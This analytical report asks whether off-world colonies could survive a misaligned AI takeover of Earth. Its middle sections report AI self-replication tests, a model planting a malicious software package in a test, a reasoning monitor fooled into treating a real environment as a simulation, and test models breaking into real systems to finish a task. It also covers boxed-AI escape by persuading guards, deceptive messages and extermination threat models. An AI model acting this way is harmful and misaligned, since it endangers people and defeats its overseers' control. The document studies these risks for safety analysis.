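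Ivliev thinks expansion happens quietly. A cautious AI would send small probes that lie dormant for long periods, use little power and copy themselves only under strict limits. If each probe made two or three more from local material, there could be between a million and a billion of them after a few million years, without any galaxy giving off unusual heat. Searches for waste heat would miss them, so Ivliev recommends looking for small artifacts on the Moon, on asteroids and in stable orbits. Even so, Ivliev doesn't think quiet probes are already here, and believes the simplest explanation for finding none is that no old civilization within reach ever got as far as building them.

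Quiet expansion is more natural for an AI that wants to preserve something than for one that wants as much matter and energy as possible, whose expansion would be hard to miss. But a quiet AI would be no safer for colonists, since its probes could still reach them.

### How little the evidence can settle

If there have been many AI takeovers, it is not enough for these explanations to apply to most of the AIs, because a single AI that didn't die, stay at home or keep quiet could fill a large part of the sky. This problem grows with the number of takeovers.

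Suppose a thorough search of the sky found no visible expansions. By the usual 5% standard, this would rule out an average of more than about three in the region whose light has reached us. If a million takeovers had happened in that region, fewer than about three in a million could have led to a visible expansion, which could reassure colonists. If one or none had happened, the search would be consistent with every misaligned AI spreading as fast as physics allows. Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord have argued that we may well be alone in the observable universe, given how little biologists know about the origin of life and intelligence. In that case, the empty sky is no evidence about how AIs behave, because nobody else has built one.

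Even the comforting case is limited, because the surveys look for AIs that take over whole galaxies, and an AI could destroy a few human settlements by doing far less. It could wipe out every colony within 100 light-years of its home, or every colony in one solar system, and then stop. No existing telescope would detect that from another galaxy.

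## Arrival by signal or shared software

An AI that took over Earth might not need a ship to reach a colony, because the colony would probably have a communication link to Earth. The AI could use that link to break into the colony's computers, or to persuade or deceive the people there. The colony might also be running the same flawed AI as Earth, in which case the AI could fail in both places without any contact between them.

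A signal travels at the speed of light and does not have to survive dust impacts or brake on arrival. It reaches Mars in 3 to 22 minutes, depending on the planets' positions, Neptune in about four hours and Proxima Centauri in 4.2 years. However, unlike a probe, which can land on bare rock and build what it needs, a signal can only act through a receiver, a computer or a person already there.

### Getting in over the link

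An AI has already written instructions for a machine on another planet. In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover made two drives on Mars along routes that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had planned from the same images and data that human planners use. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* puts the path at about 400 meters. Claude stayed on Earth and only chose where the rover should go, so the drives did not spread an AI to Mars. But if a colony's machines followed orders from Earth in the same way, an AI that controlled Earth could send them different orders.

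A colony could avoid this by having its own people approve every command. The AI would then need its own software running in the colony, and that software would have to carry out a break-in without step-by-step guidance from Earth, because a signal's round trip takes 6 to 44 minutes to Mars and eight and a half years to Proxima.

Tests of whether AI models can copy themselves between computers give some idea of how hard this would be. In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute found that five leading models posed no credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded at many of the separate steps. In May 2026, Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reported on tests by Palisade Research in which models broke into a series of computers and set up working copies of themselves. Over a year, the success rate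 rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's leading models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. Palisade had told the models to copy themselves and made the target computers easy to break into.

The copied files were about 119 gigabytes, and experts told Live Science that moving so much data across a monitored network would look suspicious. Their size would also slow a transfer between planets. The next table, calculated for this report, shows how long a copy would take to send. The larger model has 5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and the table assumes one byte for each.

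| Speed of the link | 119-gigabyte model | 5-trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kilobits per second | 15 years | 630 years |
| 2 megabits per second | 5.5 days | 8 months |
| 200 megabits per second | 80 minutes | 2.3 days |

A research outpost with a very slow link would be hard to infect this way, but a town of thousands that exchanges video and engineering files with Earth would not be.

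The AI would also need a computer to run on. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) notes that models with trillions of parameters need data centers, which a young colony might not have. Smaller models need much less computing power. Nolan reports that Anthropic's researchers ran a model with 26 billion parameters, slowly, on 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. In a simulated network of eight machines, a larger model called GLM-5.2 installed itself on all eight in four out of five trials. The smaller models could do individual steps but not the whole sequence.

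In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic's own account of the work, Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their usual rate. They also found that a model with only 9 billion parameters could get itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. Software sent from Earth to a colony might also have to deal with unfamiliar machines without help.

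Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers had launched the AI themselves, told it to spread and left the target machines without passwords. His objection is a good reason to doubt that such programs will soon spread on their own, but it is less reassuring about a superintelligence that already wanted to spread and had access to the designs of the colony's computers.

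Other assessments are more cautious. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the evidence that AI can replicate autonomously as "speculative", because the two studies it examined conflicted. But it covered only models available up to mid-2025, before most of the improvement that Palisade measured. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, says that researchers had seen the abilities needed for loss of control only in rudimentary forms in the laboratory, and that an AI would have to combine several of them over long periods in the real world. Both assessments concern existing models, which are a poor guide to the limits of a superintelligence.

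The AI might not need to send a copy of itself. A much smaller program that disabled the air supply could kill everyone, and the colonists might install it themselves. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four security incidents describes a test in which a model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to get into a real security company's database. A colony that downloaded its updates from Earth would be exposed to the same kind of attack. Checking the supplier's digital signature on an update would not help, since an AI in control of Earth could sign it with the supplier's own key.

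### Whether a hostile message can be made safe to read

People have worried about dangerous messages since the early days of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). The space magazine Supercluster cites *A for Andromeda*, a 1961 BBC series co-written by the astronomer Fred Hoyle. In it, scientists receive instructions from another galaxy for building a computer, which then tries to take over humanity.

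Hippke and Learned (2018) argue in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* that nobody can be certain a complex message has been made safe. People could print a plain text or a simple picture and study it on paper, so it could harm them only through its meaning. Anything longer or more technical would need a computer. Even TeX, which scientists use to typeset equations, is a full programming language, so a page of mathematics written in it is also a program. A compressed message would be riskier, because the reader would have to run the sender's instructions for unpacking it, which might take billions of steps.

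An earlier proposal was to open such messages on an isolated computer. Hippke and Learned reply that isolation fails if the message contains an AI, because people would have to talk to the AI to learn anything from it. They imagine keeping it in a computer on the Moon, with fusion bombs ready to destroy the machine. The AI offers a cure for cancer in return for a little more computing power, or privately offers a guard a cure for a dying daughter. News leaks out, and some people campaign for the AI's release. Hippke and Learned conclude that if there is any chance of escape in each period, the AI will eventually get out.

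That conclusion assumes that the keepers run the AI indefinitely. If they ran it for a week and then destroyed it, the total chance of escape could stay small. The claim that an AI could persuade its keepers to release it also rests mostly on argument. Uuk and colleagues found only limited evidence, from narrow experiments, that existing models have dangerous powers of persuasion, and rated it "weakly plausible". A superintelligence would presumably be much more persuasive.

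Programmers had criticized an earlier warning by the physicist Richard Carrigan that an alien signal could infect the home computers volunteers used to analyze radio-telescope data. They replied that computers keep data separate from programs, and that aliens could not attack software they had never seen. Their reply is reassuring about aliens but not about an AI on Earth, where people would have written most of the colony's software.

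Despite all this, Hippke and Learned strongly encourage people to read an alien message. They think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large, because most senders are probably friendly. If a colony knew the AI had taken over Earth, the sender would almost certainly be hostile, and the same reasoning would favor destroying the message unread. A colony that didn't know would have a harder choice, because nearly every message from Earth before a takeover would be genuine, many would be useful, and the AI's messages could look just like them.

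Plain text is also more dangerous to colonists than to people reading an alien signal. The AI would know the colonists' languages and have access to years of their letters home, so it could imitate a relative, a doctor or a government. It could claim that a war had ended or that the air system needed urgent repair. The delay would make live conversation impossible, but people on Mars would be used to exchanging recorded messages.

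The colonists could have their own AI read incoming messages first, but it might be misled. In Anthropic's assessment, one type of monitor, an AI that reads another model's reasoning to look for sabotage and reckless behavior, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning convinced it that the environment was a simulation and no real harm was being done. Other monitors did catch the behavior, including some that block dangerous actions as they happen. A screening AI would therefore be more useful if it could also watch what a program did, though a program could behave well until after the test.

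### When the colony runs the same AI

A colony could avoid every hostile signal and still fail along with Earth if both depended on the same AI. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A second backup generator, for example, adds little protection if it has the same faulty part as the first.

Four incidents involving Anthropic's Claude models show how a flaw can persist across related systems. In each, testers gave a model a hacking exercise and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected, and it broke into real outside systems. Across the four different models involved, Anthropic found the same tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real and the same willingness to cause harm to complete a task, at varying levels of severity. Its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and it could not identify a single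 root cause. In later simulations modeled on one incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

If a colony on Mars had copied any of these models, it would also have copied the flaws, and the tests used on Earth would not have caught them there either. Switching to another company's AI might not be enough, since other companies have disclosed similar incidents. Similar training methods may produce similar faults.

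Copies that share a flaw may not all fail at once, however. One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When researchers reran the episode from various points, it kept attacking in most of the runs. The same model can behave differently in nearly the same situation, so sharing a model makes simultaneous failures more likely but not certain.

These incidents involved no concealment, no cooperation between copies and no goals beyond the exercise. A more capable AI with a hidden goal would be worse, because it might behave well for as long as people could stop it. The copy on Mars could then treat news that Earth had fallen, or a sudden silence, as a sign that it was safe to act. It would need no instructions from Earth, so cutting the link afterward wouldn't stop it.

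Sharing a model with Earth would make colonists safer if the flaw appeared on Earth first and they switched off their copy in time. This works only if they can live without the AI. If it runs the air, water and power, switching it off might kill them.

### Rendall's argument that a signal needs a recipient

Ord's claim that misaligned AI is "almost completely correlated" between planets depends partly on information traveling at the speed of light. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that transmission needs "not only a sender, but recipients". Many settlements would keep in touch, but probably not all of them. Some groups would leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, and others might leave to protect humanity from extinction. Such groups could isolate themselves, and only a few would have to succeed for humanity to have a long future.

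The argument relies on there being many settlements. Suppose, with figures invented here for illustration, that there are ten and each has a 20% chance of keeping hostile signals out. If the chances are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one succeeds. But the AI might find a trick that works on all of them, such as exploiting a fault in software they all use. If there is a 50% chance of that, the chance that at least one stays safe falls to about 45%.

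Rendall concedes that isolation would probably not be complete. Even totalitarian states in the twentieth century couldn't stop everyone from listening to foreign radio, and a superintelligence could be extremely good at tricking people into tuning in. Some settlements might use superintelligences of their own to block communication, but then the colonists would have to build those safely. Others might give up modern technology, or lose it in a disaster, and live on in Neolithic conditions.

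That last possibility would not work anywhere people could settle in the solar system. A commenter on Rendall's post pointed out that living on another planet would probably require technology at least as advanced as today's. On Mars, people who gave up their machines would suffocate. People might manage without computers on a planet with breathable air, but nobody has found one.

Cutting its link to Earth also doesn't protect a colony from an AI it already runs. Suppose, for illustration, that after a takeover on Earth, the AI has a 20% chance of destroying the colony through its computers, a 20% chance of doing so by deceiving its people, and a 20% chance of doing so because the colony runs the same AI. If these risks are independent, the total chance is 49%, not counting any ship the AI might send. If isolation cuts the chances of infection and deception to 2% each, the total only falls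 to 23%, nearly all of it from the shared model.

### What a colony would have to give up

Complete isolation would be hard on a small settlement. Without software updates, the colonists would have to find and fix their own bugs. Without designs from Earth, thousands of people would have to invent replacements for pumps, reactors and chips, work that billions share on Earth. They might have no treatment for a new disease or crop blight. They would also have to give up most trade, because modern machinery contains so many chips and so much software. A colony that shut off its radio but kept buying water pumps would still be importing programs from Earth.

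A colony needs years of help from Earth before it can survive alone, and that help could bring in the software that later destroys it. If the colony cut itself off too early, it would be safe from that software but might die because it couldn't make a spare part.

A partly isolated colony would give up much less. By Hippke and Learned's reasoning, plain text and simple pictures carry no technical risk if people can read them on paper. The colony could accept news, letters and medical papers in that form, and refuse programs, compressed files and machines that nobody there could inspect. It could also keep the computers that control the air supply disconnected from the ones that receive messages. The colonists would still have to be careful with recipes, because instructions for making a drug can be short enough to print and still produce something that nobody in the colony understands.

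### Whether isolation must begin before the takeover

A warning from Earth could not overtake an attack sent by signal, since both would travel at the speed of light. If the AI sent its attack before anyone noticed the takeover, the attack would reach the colony first. Living on Mars or at Proxima would give colonists no extra time to react, because the distance would delay both signals equally.

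Colonists could gain some time by waiting a year before opening anything they received. If Earth fell suddenly and visibly during that year, they could delete everything still unopened. This would be a good defense against an AI that moved fast. If the AI prepared in secret, they would have to guess when the preparations began, because a harmful program might have been in their computers for a decade.

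Cutting the link after a takeover would stop new attacks but would not remove malicious software that had already arrived. To avoid that risk, the colony would have to stop accepting software before any AI capable of a takeover could have tampered with it, and nobody is likely to know that date in advance. The colonists would be giving up a great deal, possibly for generations, to guard against a disaster that might never happen, and they would face constant pressure to reconnect.

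Colonists might also believe they were isolated when they were not. Anthropic's testers wrongly thought their exercises were cut off from the internet, and four incidents resulted. One took place in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after a first search through about 141,000 records had missed it. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. The episode therefore supports the value of isolation, but it also shows how easily isolation fails.

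### Whether one listener is enough

Hippke and Learned think people might be able to contain a dangerous message received once, in one place, but not a repeated message that amateurs can pick up. A determined AI would repeat its message, and with a fraction of a Dyson swarm's power it could broadcast strongly enough for a simple antenna to receive it. The colony's government could not control who listened just by guarding the main dish.

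The next table is an illustration made for this reference. It shows the chance that a colony stays isolated if its isolation has a fixed chance of breaking each year.

| Chance of a break each year | Still isolated after 100 years | Still isolated after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

A colony of 10,000 people would face the 1% annual risk in the top row if each person had about a one-in-a-million chance per year of listening and then doing something disastrous. The risk would fall if the AI stopped transmitting or the colonists lost interest. If it started at 1% and halved every year, the total risk over all time would be less than 2%.

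Whether the AI could succeed by persuading one listener depends mainly on what that person can do. Someone who hears it on a homemade radio but can't run a program or change the air supply can only try to persuade other people. An engineer with access to the main computers could quickly undo everyone else's precautions. A colony could reduce this danger by requiring several people to approve any change to critical machines, as some countries do for launching nuclear weapons. The AI would then have to convince a group whose members could check its story with one another, which is harder than fooling one person, though groups can be fooled too, as happens in cults. None of these precautions would stop a probe, which doesn't need anyone to listen.

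## Whether it would bother to pursue distant colonies

An AI that could reach a colony might still leave it alone. Hardly anyone in this debate expects a misaligned AI to hate people. Those who expect it to pursue colonists think it would do so to use the material around them or to stop them from building something that could threaten it. Others think a few thousand people on a distant world would not be worth attacking, or that sparing them would take so few resources that even slight concern for them would be enough.

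### Colonies in the way

Most people in this debate start from two claims in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about calculating digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims help with almost every final goal, so very different AIs would tend to share them. Bostrom lists staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming smarter, developing better technology and acquiring resources. He built on papers by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who had called such tendencies the "basic drives" of advanced AI.

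An AI would threaten colonies by seeking resources, and Bostrom argues that modest goals would not stop it from seeking them beyond its own planet. An AI that cared only about what happened on its own planet could still use material from other star systems to build computers that worked out better ways to run the planet, and to surround it with stronger defenses. An AI that wanted to make exactly 32 paperclips might go on gathering resources afterward to keep checking the count. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the AI would have no reason to stop unless something else it wanted competed for the effort. Self-copying probes would let it expand with little effort, because a single successful probe could start the settlement of everything within reach.

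An AI expanding for these reasons would destroy colonies as a side effect. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt superintelligence development, compares humans to crabgrass on a construction site. MIRI expects that if an AI rapidly built self-copying machinery, waste and heat alone could make Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

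People on other worlds would escape that heat, but a Dyson swarm would affect them too. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI could kill everyone on Earth by surrounding the Sun and letting the planet freeze. Earth might not freeze, because the collectors would have to shed waste heat, much of which would reach the planets as infrared. But plants and ordinary solar panels cannot use infrared, so colonists on Mars would starve unless they had nuclear power to light their greenhouses. A nuclear-powered colony on one of Saturn's moons could live without sunlight, and would be in danger only if the AI wanted to use that moon.

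Colonists would choose a system around another star for the same things an AI would want, such as a steady star and plenty of accessible rock, which would make their colony a target. A colony in a dim system with few resources would be less of a target, but harder to live in.

The instrumental convergence thesis describes a tendency, and Bostrom allows for exceptions. An AI might refrain from developing a technology because its final goal forbade it, it had promised not to, or the technology could help rebels if the AI's rule became unstable. Self-copying probes are an obvious candidate for the last exception. An AI might also see no point in spreading, as Popov expects. Any of these reasons could save a colony around another star, but they would give less protection to one on Mars, which an AI could reach with ordinary rockets.

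### Survivors who might build a rival

Soares gives a second reason a superintelligence might kill people, which applies even if they own nothing useful to it. Humans who have built one superintelligence can build another, which might be able to compete with the first even though humans could not. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill everyone than to protect all its infrastructure from whatever people built next. Monitoring them would also be hard, since clever people would try to get around it. MIRI makes the same argument and adds that an AI with an easy way to permanently eliminate all rivals would probably take it.

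Colonists would fit this description well. They would have computers, know what had happened on Earth, and have a strong reason to build their own AI for protection.

The objection is that a superintelligence could deal with this threat without killing anybody. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher commenting on Soares's essay, thinks that even a moderately advanced civilization could keep the risk of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion using less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter suggested giving every human several superintelligent guards, which would take little energy compared with what a human body already uses.

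However, the guards would have to be where the people are, because watching from Earth becomes less useful with distance. Suppose colonists build a rival superintelligence that dismantles a planet in 31 years, as Armstrong and Sandberg imagine for Mercury. If the colony is L light-years away, the AI on Earth sees the work begin after L years, and a probe at 0.8c takes another 1.25 × L years to arrive, so the response comes too late if the colony is more than about 14 light-years away. By then the rival would have a whole star's power and could defend itself. An AI that took this danger seriously could wait and see with Mars, since news from there takes minutes to arrive, but would want machines in place around other stars before anyone started building there.

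Armstrong and Sandberg describe something similar when they ask why a civilization would spread at all. A dominant group with no other use for the universe might fill it with "police probes" to block escape and to keep other civilizations from claiming the galaxies first, since holding back is risky and spreading takes few resources. The probes could stay hidden and do nothing unless somebody broke the rules.

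A colony kept alive under guard would succeed if its purpose was to save some people. But if its purpose was to protect the many generations who might live around other stars, it would have lost nearly all of them, because it may never grow or build advanced technology.

### What pursuit would cost

Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion design, a 15-ton probe launched at 0.8c, has about 9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy, which the Sun emits in 2.4 millionths of a second. With the losses they assume in the collectors and launcher, a complete Dyson swarm would need about 14 millionths of a second to collect the launch energy. The next table, calculated for this reference, applies the same losses to other launches.

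| Launch | Energy carried | Output of a complete swarm needed |
|---|---|---|
| One 500-ton craft to Saturn at 0.01c | 2 × 10¹⁸ joules | 0.04 millionths of a second |
| One 15-ton probe to a star at 0.8c | 9 × 10²⁰ joules | 14 millionths of a second |
| A 15-ton probe to each of 10,000 star systems | 9 × 10²⁴ joules | 0.14 seconds |
| One probe to a star at 0.8c with a 500-ton replicator | 1.5 × 10²⁸ joules | 4 minutes |

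The 15-ton probe is based on a 30-gram replicator. The last row shows what a launch would require, including braking fuel, if the lightest possible replicator weighs 500 tons. Even then, the AI could send one to every star system within 100 light-years using about a month's output.

The energy needed would matter more before the swarm existed. Including the launcher's losses, sending a single 15-ton probe at 0.8c would take almost three years of humanity's present energy use. An AI that had just taken over Earth would have better uses for that much energy, so people around other stars would be safe from fast probes for some years or decades, but people on Mars would get no such delay.

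An AI might also value the near future far more than the distant future, and so not care about a star it would take a century to reach. Suppose it valued energy 10% less for every year it had to wait. A swarm around another star would yield about as much energy each year as the one at home, and launching a probe to build it would use what the home swarm produces in 14 millionths of a second. Allowing 31 years to build the new swarm, the probe would be worth launching to any star within about 200 light-years. If the value of energy halved with each year of waiting, the limit would be about 8 light-years, which still includes Proxima. These figures are illustrative and assume that energy around another star would be as useful to the AI as energy at home. They suggest that an AI's impatience would have to be extreme to protect a colony in the nearest systems.

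### Reasons to spare people

An AI would also give up very little by sparing people. Christiano guesses that killing everyone would give it only a billionth to a trillionth more resources. The main loss from sparing them would be delay, because industry would have to grow slowly enough to keep Earth livable. Christiano thinks the delay would be closer to a month than a year. Ord estimates that about three galaxies a year slip out of reach, so a month's delay would lose about a quarter of a galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a probe travelling at 0.99c could reach roughly 4 billion galaxies, so the loss would be about 6 parts in 100 billion, which is within Christiano's range.

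When the stakes are this small, a faint preference either way would outweigh them. Christiano notes that people spend far more than a trillionth of their resources (about $100 a year for all of humanity) on things like protecting the environment and treating fictional characters well. An AI whose preferences had formed in a messy way might care at least that much about the civilization that made it. Christiano also thinks it might spare people in case somebody more powerful was testing it. For example, humans who kept control of their own AI could run simulations in which an AI wrongly believes it has won, and reward AIs that behave kindly.

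*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimates that if misaligned AI took over, about half of all people would die on average, with about a 25% chance that nobody would survive. Redwood thinks there is an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and that a small motive would usually be enough. It might not be enough if the AI was very impatient, if several AIs were racing to build industry and could not agree to slow down, or if sparing people was such a low priority that the AI never did it. Redwood calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and one reader who commented on them put the chance of even slight concern for people at no more than 10% to 15%.

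Soares agrees that an AI might well care a little about something resembling humans, but doubts that this would help. He expects an AI to replace humanity with a version it liked better, just as people who want to preserve nature would still change it if they could, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives examples of how slight concern could go wrong. An AI might copy everyone's brain into a computer and leave them there, grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of the world, or decide that all animals count equally and build a paradise for nematodes.

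These examples are good reasons to doubt that slight concern would lead to a pleasant future, but they are weaker evidence that it would lead to extinction, because several of them leave people alive. Soares partly concedes this, saying he is not arguing with high confidence against humanity keeping a small future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. He hasn't thought much about which of these is likely, because he cares far more about losing the rest of the universe.

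Trade is a less promising reason for an AI to spare a colony. Economists since David Ricardo have known that a party that is better at making everything can still gain from trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that this stops being true once the stronger party gains more by replacing the weaker one, as people did with horses after inventing the car. Soares similarly argues that an AI would take people apart once it could turn their matter into better trading partners. At interstellar distances, colonists would have almost nothing to sell except information, which an AI could copy once and keep. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store scans of human brains in case it later met aliens who wanted to buy them, but it could make those scans on Earth, so this would be no reason to keep a colony.

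### When a colony would be treated differently

In a discussion under Rendall's post, one reader objected that most misaligned AIs would probably not want to hunt down tiny remnants of humanity, though one that did could send a probe. Rendall agreed that hunting down hermit settlements would take a strange set of motives. The reader then asked why an AI would bother to kill the Sentinelese, a small group who live on an island in the Bay of Bengal and reject contact with outsiders. Many of the possible answers, such as wanting to turn all available matter into computers, would apply equally to people on Pluto. Anyone who believes that an AI would kill the Sentinelese therefore has little reason to expect it to ignore a distant colony.

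The Sentinelese have survived partly because nobody needs their island and partly because the Indian government forbids people to go there. Their neighbors, the Great Andamanese, lived on larger islands that the British settled in the nineteenth century. Nearly all of them died within a century, mostly from disease, though the settlers didn't set out to exterminate them. If this is a guide, being remote and harmless protects people only until somebody has a use for the place where they live.

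If an AI would spare a colony because keeping people alive takes few resources or because they are interesting to study, it would probably spare people on Earth for the same reason, and the colony would not be needed to prevent extinction. The colony would matter only if the AI killed everyone on Earth but left the colonists alone, so the AI would need a reason to treat the two groups differently.

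One such motive is to remove only those who could interfere. Christiano thinks an AI is most likely to kill large numbers of people when it is weak or fighting other AIs, because it may need to carry out threats or seize resources quickly. Colonists with no weapons and no influence on Earth would not be part of that fight. But if they could later build a rival superintelligence, sparing them would only postpone the problem, and the AI would have more power to deal with it once the fighting was over.

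An AI might also want just one planet. Christiano suggests that it might care specifically about turning Earth into a giant data center. Bostrom would reply that such an AI could still use computers and defenses elsewhere. That follows if the AI tries to get as much as possible of what it wants, but not if it stops when the result is good enough, or if it dislikes change, which Redwood Research considers possible. Nobody knows which kind of AI today's training methods would produce. If several AIs shared power, though, restraint by one would not be enough, because any of the others could expand unless something stopped it.

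The colonists' best hope might be that the AI neglects them. On Earth, fast industrial growth would kill people unless the AI slowed down or built shelters to protect them. A self-sufficient colony is already a shelter, so the AI would only have to leave it alone. This matters in exactly the cases where Redwood thinks slight concern for humans would fail to protect them. An AI that was impatient, racing its rivals or too busy for small priorities might ruin Earth while having nothing to gain yet from crossing the solar system to attack a few thousand people. But its industry would keep growing, and neglect would stop protecting the colonists once the AI needed their world.

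Other motives would make colonists worse off than people on Earth. Some people hope that a superintelligence would mine asteroids and leave Earth as a wilderness. Soares answers that it could use both, since going to space does not require it to give up Earth. Even if it did leave Earth alone, colonists on asteroids and small moons would be living on what it had chosen to mine. An AI that wanted to preserve a sample of humanity might also be satisfied with the billions of people on Earth and have no reason to spare the colonists.

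The next table, an illustration made for this report, starts from rounded versions of Redwood's estimates of how a takeover could lead to extinction. The middle column is a guess at the chance that each cause would also destroy a self-sufficient colony.

| Cause of extinction on Earth | Chance, given a takeover | Chance that it also ends the colony | Chance of losing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 90% | 13.5% |
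| Killing people to gain or keep power | 4% | 50% | 2% |
| Actively wanting people dead | 4% | 95% | 3.8% |
| Total | 23% | 84% on average | 19.3% |

With these guesses, the colony lowers the chance of extinction after a takeover by about 4 percentage points, or a sixth. If the chance of a takeover is 10%, the overall reduction is 0.4 points. The simpler model at the start of this reference would have given 1.6 points for the same 84% chance of spread, because it assumed that a takeover always killed everyone on Earth. Someone who believes that an AI would probably spare people should therefore worry less about extinction and expect less from colonies.

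The result depends most on the first row, the guessed chance that industrial expansion would end the colony. If that chance were only 50%, the chance of losing everyone would fall to about 13%, and the colony would remove more than two-fifths of the risk. Most of the disagreement about an AI's motives is about this number, which is high if the AI's ambitions have no limit and low if it is likely to stop at one planet. The number also depends on the period considered. Redwood Research counts only deaths within 300 years of a takeover, but an AI that had ignored a colony for that long could still arrive later.

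## Whether a colony could hide or hold out

If an AI sent probes after a colony, the colonists could try to hide or survive the attack. Settlers on Mars could not hide, since their town's location would be well known. Colonists among the asteroids or beyond Neptune would have more places to hide, but their waste heat could reveal them.

### How far away a settlement's heat shows

Lamps, pumps, reactors and human bodies turn the energy they use into heat, which a settlement surrounded by vacuum loses mainly as infrared light. *Technosignatures in the Thermal Infrared* (2019) notes that the laws of thermodynamics require any technology that uses energy to give off heat.

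Infrared telescopes can detect a reactor's heat from far away. *Infrared Monitoring of Nuclear Power in Space* (Hafemeister, 1989) considered a proposed American space reactor that would give off 2.4 megawatts of heat. With a one-second exposure, a telescope on a Hawaiian mountain could have detected it from about 700,000 km away, nearly twice the distance to the Moon.

The James Webb Space Telescope can do far better. In *JWST sighting of decameter main-belt asteroids and view on meteorite sources*, Burdanov, de Wit and colleagues (2025) found 139 previously unknown asteroids, some only about 10 meters wide, in Webb's images of a nearby star. To measure how faint an object they could detect, they added fake asteroids to the images. Their software found all of those with a brightness of at least 1.5 microjanskys (a unit of brightness at a single wavelength, here 15 microns) and half of those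 at 0.5 microjanskys.

An example calculated for this reference applies that limit to a settlement. Suppose 100 people use 10 kilowatts each, about what an average American uses when all fuels are counted. The settlement gives off 1 megawatt, and its radiators are at room temperature. At five times the Earth–Sun distance, that megawatt has spread over a sphere of 7 × 10²⁴ square meters, so a telescope receives about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ watts per square meter of mirror. The standard formula for the glow of a warm object gives a brightness of 0.5 microjanskys at 15 microns, right at Webb's limit. Brightness falls with the square of the distance, so for a settlement that gives off P megawatts:

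range in Earth–Sun distances = 5 × √P

| People | Heat given off | Webb could see it out to |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 megawatt | 5 Earth–Sun distances, about as far as Jupiter |
| 1,000 | 10 megawatts | 16, between Saturn and Uranus |
| 10,000 | 100 megawatts | 50, beyond Neptune |
| 1 million | 10 gigawatts | 500 |

The ranges are probably too short, because people who grow all their food under lamps would use more than 10 kilowatts each.

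An AI that spotted a colony's heat would still have to recognize it as a settlement. In the asteroid belt, a 1-megawatt habitat would look about as bright to the Webb telescope as an ordinary rock 50 meters wide, and there are a great many of those. *An Infrared Search in Our Solar System* (Papagiannis, 1985) proposed looking for alien colonies by searching a satellite's catalogue of more than 10,000 objects for anything much warmer than its distance from the Sun could explain. *A Proposed Infrared Search for Artificial Kuiper Belt Objects* (Matloff, 2004) extended the idea to the icy bodies beyond Neptune. They are at about −220°C, so a room-temperature habitat would stand out much more there than among the asteroids.

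The search would also take time. Webb sees only a tiny patch of sky at once, and covering the band within 5 degrees of the plane of the planets' orbits would take nearly 6 million patches. At four hours per patch, one telescope would need about 2,600 years. A thousand telescopes would need less than three years, and an AI with the industry described earlier could build that many.

### Ways to hide the heat

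To hide their heat, colonists could point their radiators away from Earth. Hafemeister discusses an American company's idea for a "radiator in a waste basket", which would send its heat out in a cone about 90 degrees wide. That cone would cover about 15% of the sky, and a spacecraft passing through it would detect the heat. Colonists could also use bigger, colder radiators, as Centauri Dreams' *Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies* suggests. Radiating 100 megawatts takes about a quarter of a square kilometer at room temperature and about 280 square kilometers at −223°C.

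The most promising way to hide a colony's waste heat is to melt ice with it. Hafemeister calculated that 300 tonnes of ice would absorb all the waste heat from a 100-second burst of a very powerful reactor. By the same arithmetic, 10,000 colonists giving off 100 megawatts of heat would melt 26,000 tonnes a day. A cubic kilometer of ice would last them nearly a century, and an icy body 100 km wide could contain hundreds of thousands of cubic kilometers. Any heat that leaked out would spread over the whole surface and add less than 1% to the heat the surface gets from the faint sunlight. A colony deep inside such a body might be impossible to find by its heat.

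Visible light is easier to hide. Loeb and Turner (2011) calculated in *Detection Technique for Artificially-Illuminated Objects in the Outer Solar System and Beyond* that an 8-meter telescope could detect the lights of a city like Tokyo at Neptune's distance in under 10 minutes, but they acknowledge that the occupants could live underground.

### What Earth already knows

A buried colony would stay hidden only if nobody knew its location. Space agencies track launches, and the organization that built the colony would have files on its site, its reactor, the thickness of its walls and which spare parts it was short of. An AI that took over Earth would have access to all these records.

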